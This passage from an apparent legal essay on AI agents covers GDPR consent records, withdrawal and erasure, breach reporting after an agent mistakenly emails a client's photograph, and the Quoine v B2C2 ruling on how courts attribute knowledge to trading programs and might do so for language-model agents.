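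The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, suggests that a firm keep details of the session in which a person consented and a copy of the information the person saw at the time. It says pointing to a correctly configured website is not enough. Zhao treats an agent's configuration in the same way (section 4).

A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Suppose a client agrees to let the firm show a photograph of her living room on its website. The agent publishes it on 1 May, and she withdraws her consent on 1 June. The publication in May remains lawful, but the firm must take the photograph down and, unless it has another legal basis, delete it. The firm may keep the evidence it needs to defend a legal claim. The record should therefore contain both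 the original consent and the time of withdrawal.

### A right without the means, and the means without a right

Suppose the agent had also emailed the photograph to a stranger by mistake. The client can require the firm to erase its copy, and the firm must pass the request on to everyone who received the photograph, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The firm must also document the mistake as a data breach. It must report the breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put the client at risk. But the client's right to erasure doesn't give the firm a way to delete a copy on the stranger's phone.

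The opposite happened in *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal about two trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 a fault on the exchange led B2C2's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades in its own database. This was technically easy, but Quoine's terms said that completed orders were irreversible. The court held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract and rejected its argument that the trades were void for mistake.

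The judges decided whether B2C2 had known of the mistake by asking what its programmer knew when writing the program. They could rely on the programmer's knowledge because the program did only what the programmer had told it to. The trial judge left open how a court should assess knowledge when a computer uses artificial intelligence and might be said to have a mind of its own. The programmer of a language-model agent may have no expectation about a particular trade, so a court would have to consider what someone else knew, perhaps the principal who wrote the grant or the operator who watched the agent run.
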